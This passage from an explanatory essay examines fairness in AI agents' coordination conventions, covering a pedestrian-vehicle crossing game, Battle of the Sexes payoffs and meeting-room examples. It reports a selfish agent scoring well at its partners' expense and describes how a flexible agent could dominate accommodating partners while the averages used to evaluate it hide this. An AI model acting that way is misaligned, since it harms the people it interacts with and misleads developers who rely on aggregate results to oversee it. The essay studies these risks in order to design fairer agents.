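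The pairs' combined score was nearly four times as high with the norms prompt as with a plain description of the game. It was 43 percent higher than for pairs of two people and 51 percent higher than with social chain-of-thought. The participants' own scores were highest with the agent given the norms prompt, averaging 68 points, so the agent did not raise the total by taking points from them.

One of the prompt's rules is harder to defend as fair. In the human games, vehicles were more likely to go first even from evenly matched starts, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the unequal collision penalties. Their prompt turned this tendency into an instruction by telling vehicles that they could "behave more assertively and maintain priority" and telling pedestrians to be more yielding.

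The penalties give the pedestrian more reason to yield. Suppose yielding earns 50 points and going first earns 100, ignoring the cost of changing speed. A pedestrian who thinks the vehicle is more than 20 percent likely to push ahead should then yield, while the vehicle's threshold is 25 percent. But following this reasoning leaves the worse outcome to whoever would suffer more in a crash. If the vehicle always went first, it would earn 1,000 points over ten crossings and the pedestrian 500. Taking turns would earn each of them 750, which removes the inequality without lowering the total. The total would also be the same if pedestrians always went first.

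The experiment could not test turn-taking between regular partners, because Yang and colleagues mixed the pairings to prevent players from returning favours. Each participant also played both roles equally often, so a participant's average score would not reveal a disadvantage to pedestrians. Yang and colleagues say the norms agent's scores were well balanced between the two roles when programs played each other.

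### Copying an unfair practice

Most of these methods come from games in which both sides want the same outcome, so they teach an agent to find a convention but not to choose a fair one. In the Battle of the Sexes, every schedule that avoids collisions gives the pair the same total payoff, so an agent that maximises the total has no reason to prefer alternation. Training the agent in both roles doesn't help by itself, because an agent that is the favoured player in half its games gets the same average payoff under dominance as under alternation.

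An agent that learns by observing a group can perpetuate an unfair convention. Suppose an office's records show that the sales team always gets the good meeting room and the support team always moves. An agent that learns from these records will claim the room every week if it works for sales and give it up every week if it works for support. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group is already playing an equilibrium, but this does not exclude dominance conventions, which are also equilibria. The agent may also make the practice harder to change, because it will keep giving up the room when a person on the support team might eventually have complained.

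There is a reasonable case for following local practice anyway. An agent that ignores it causes collisions, which hurt both sides, and the records may leave out a good reason for the pattern, such as the sales team needing the room's screen for customers. A newcomer who imposed strict alternation could do more harm than good.

However, an agent has options besides copying a pattern or disrupting it. If it works for the favoured side, it can offer the other side a turn and announce this in advance. With payoffs of 10 and 7, the other side gains 3 points by accepting and the agent's side loses 3, without a collision. Ending the pattern is much harder for an agent on the less favoured side, which may have to start a dispute. An agent should probably ask its user before giving up a benefit, but it can at least point out that the same team has moved every week.

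### What would add fairness

Designers could penalise unequal payoffs. The most direct evidence is that the simulated loss-averse learners learned much faster to take turns with a penalty for falling behind over two rounds. A penalty based on single rounds could backfire. If training subtracted half of each round's gap in the Battle of the Exes, giving way would be worth −0.5, less than a collision.

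Rewarding an agent for the pair's total score does not reward it for sharing points fairly, because moving points from one player to the other leaves the total unchanged. Yang and colleagues trained one agent to maximise its own score and another with added rewards for the pair's total score and for following its opponents' norms. The first did reasonably well, largely at its opponents' expense. The second had the highest scores for itself and for the pair, but it also had twice the penalty for risking a collision, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added rewards.

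Explicit proposals to take turns could remove the need to guess. "You have the room this week and I'll have it next week" settles both the pattern and who goes first, which the written principle for language models could not do. People took turns far more reliably when they could exchange messages, and they also cooperated more with S#. S# can propose alternation, but its designers wrote its sharing plans and messages. An agent that learned to make proposals purely from its own earnings could just as well learn to propose that it always gets the room.

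Training agents with partners who resist would make dominance less rewarding. Yang and colleagues trained both of their agents against the same varied set of opponents, and the selfish one still took advantage, so variety alone did not prevent this. This was a weak test of resistance, though, because the opponents' strategies were fixed and a new opponent was drawn for each game, so none could learn to resist.

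The share of firm partners needed to deter an agent from trying to dominate depends on how flexible the agent is. Suppose a pair is alternating in the Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7, and ten of the partner's turns remain. Some partners resist once and then give in, and others never give in. Compared with continuing to alternate, an agent that always insists on its preferred option gains 20 points with each partner who gives in and loses 70 with each who doesn't, so insisting raises its expected score only if more than 78 percent give in. An agent that goes back to alternating after two refusals loses only 14 points with a firm partner, provided that partner also goes back to alternating. Trying to dominate raises this agent's expected score if more than 41 percent give in.

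A flexible agent could therefore learn to share with firm partners and dominate the rest, even if more than half of its training partners resisted. Developers would not see this in its average results with firm partners. They would have to check how the most accommodating partners fared and train the agent on that result too.
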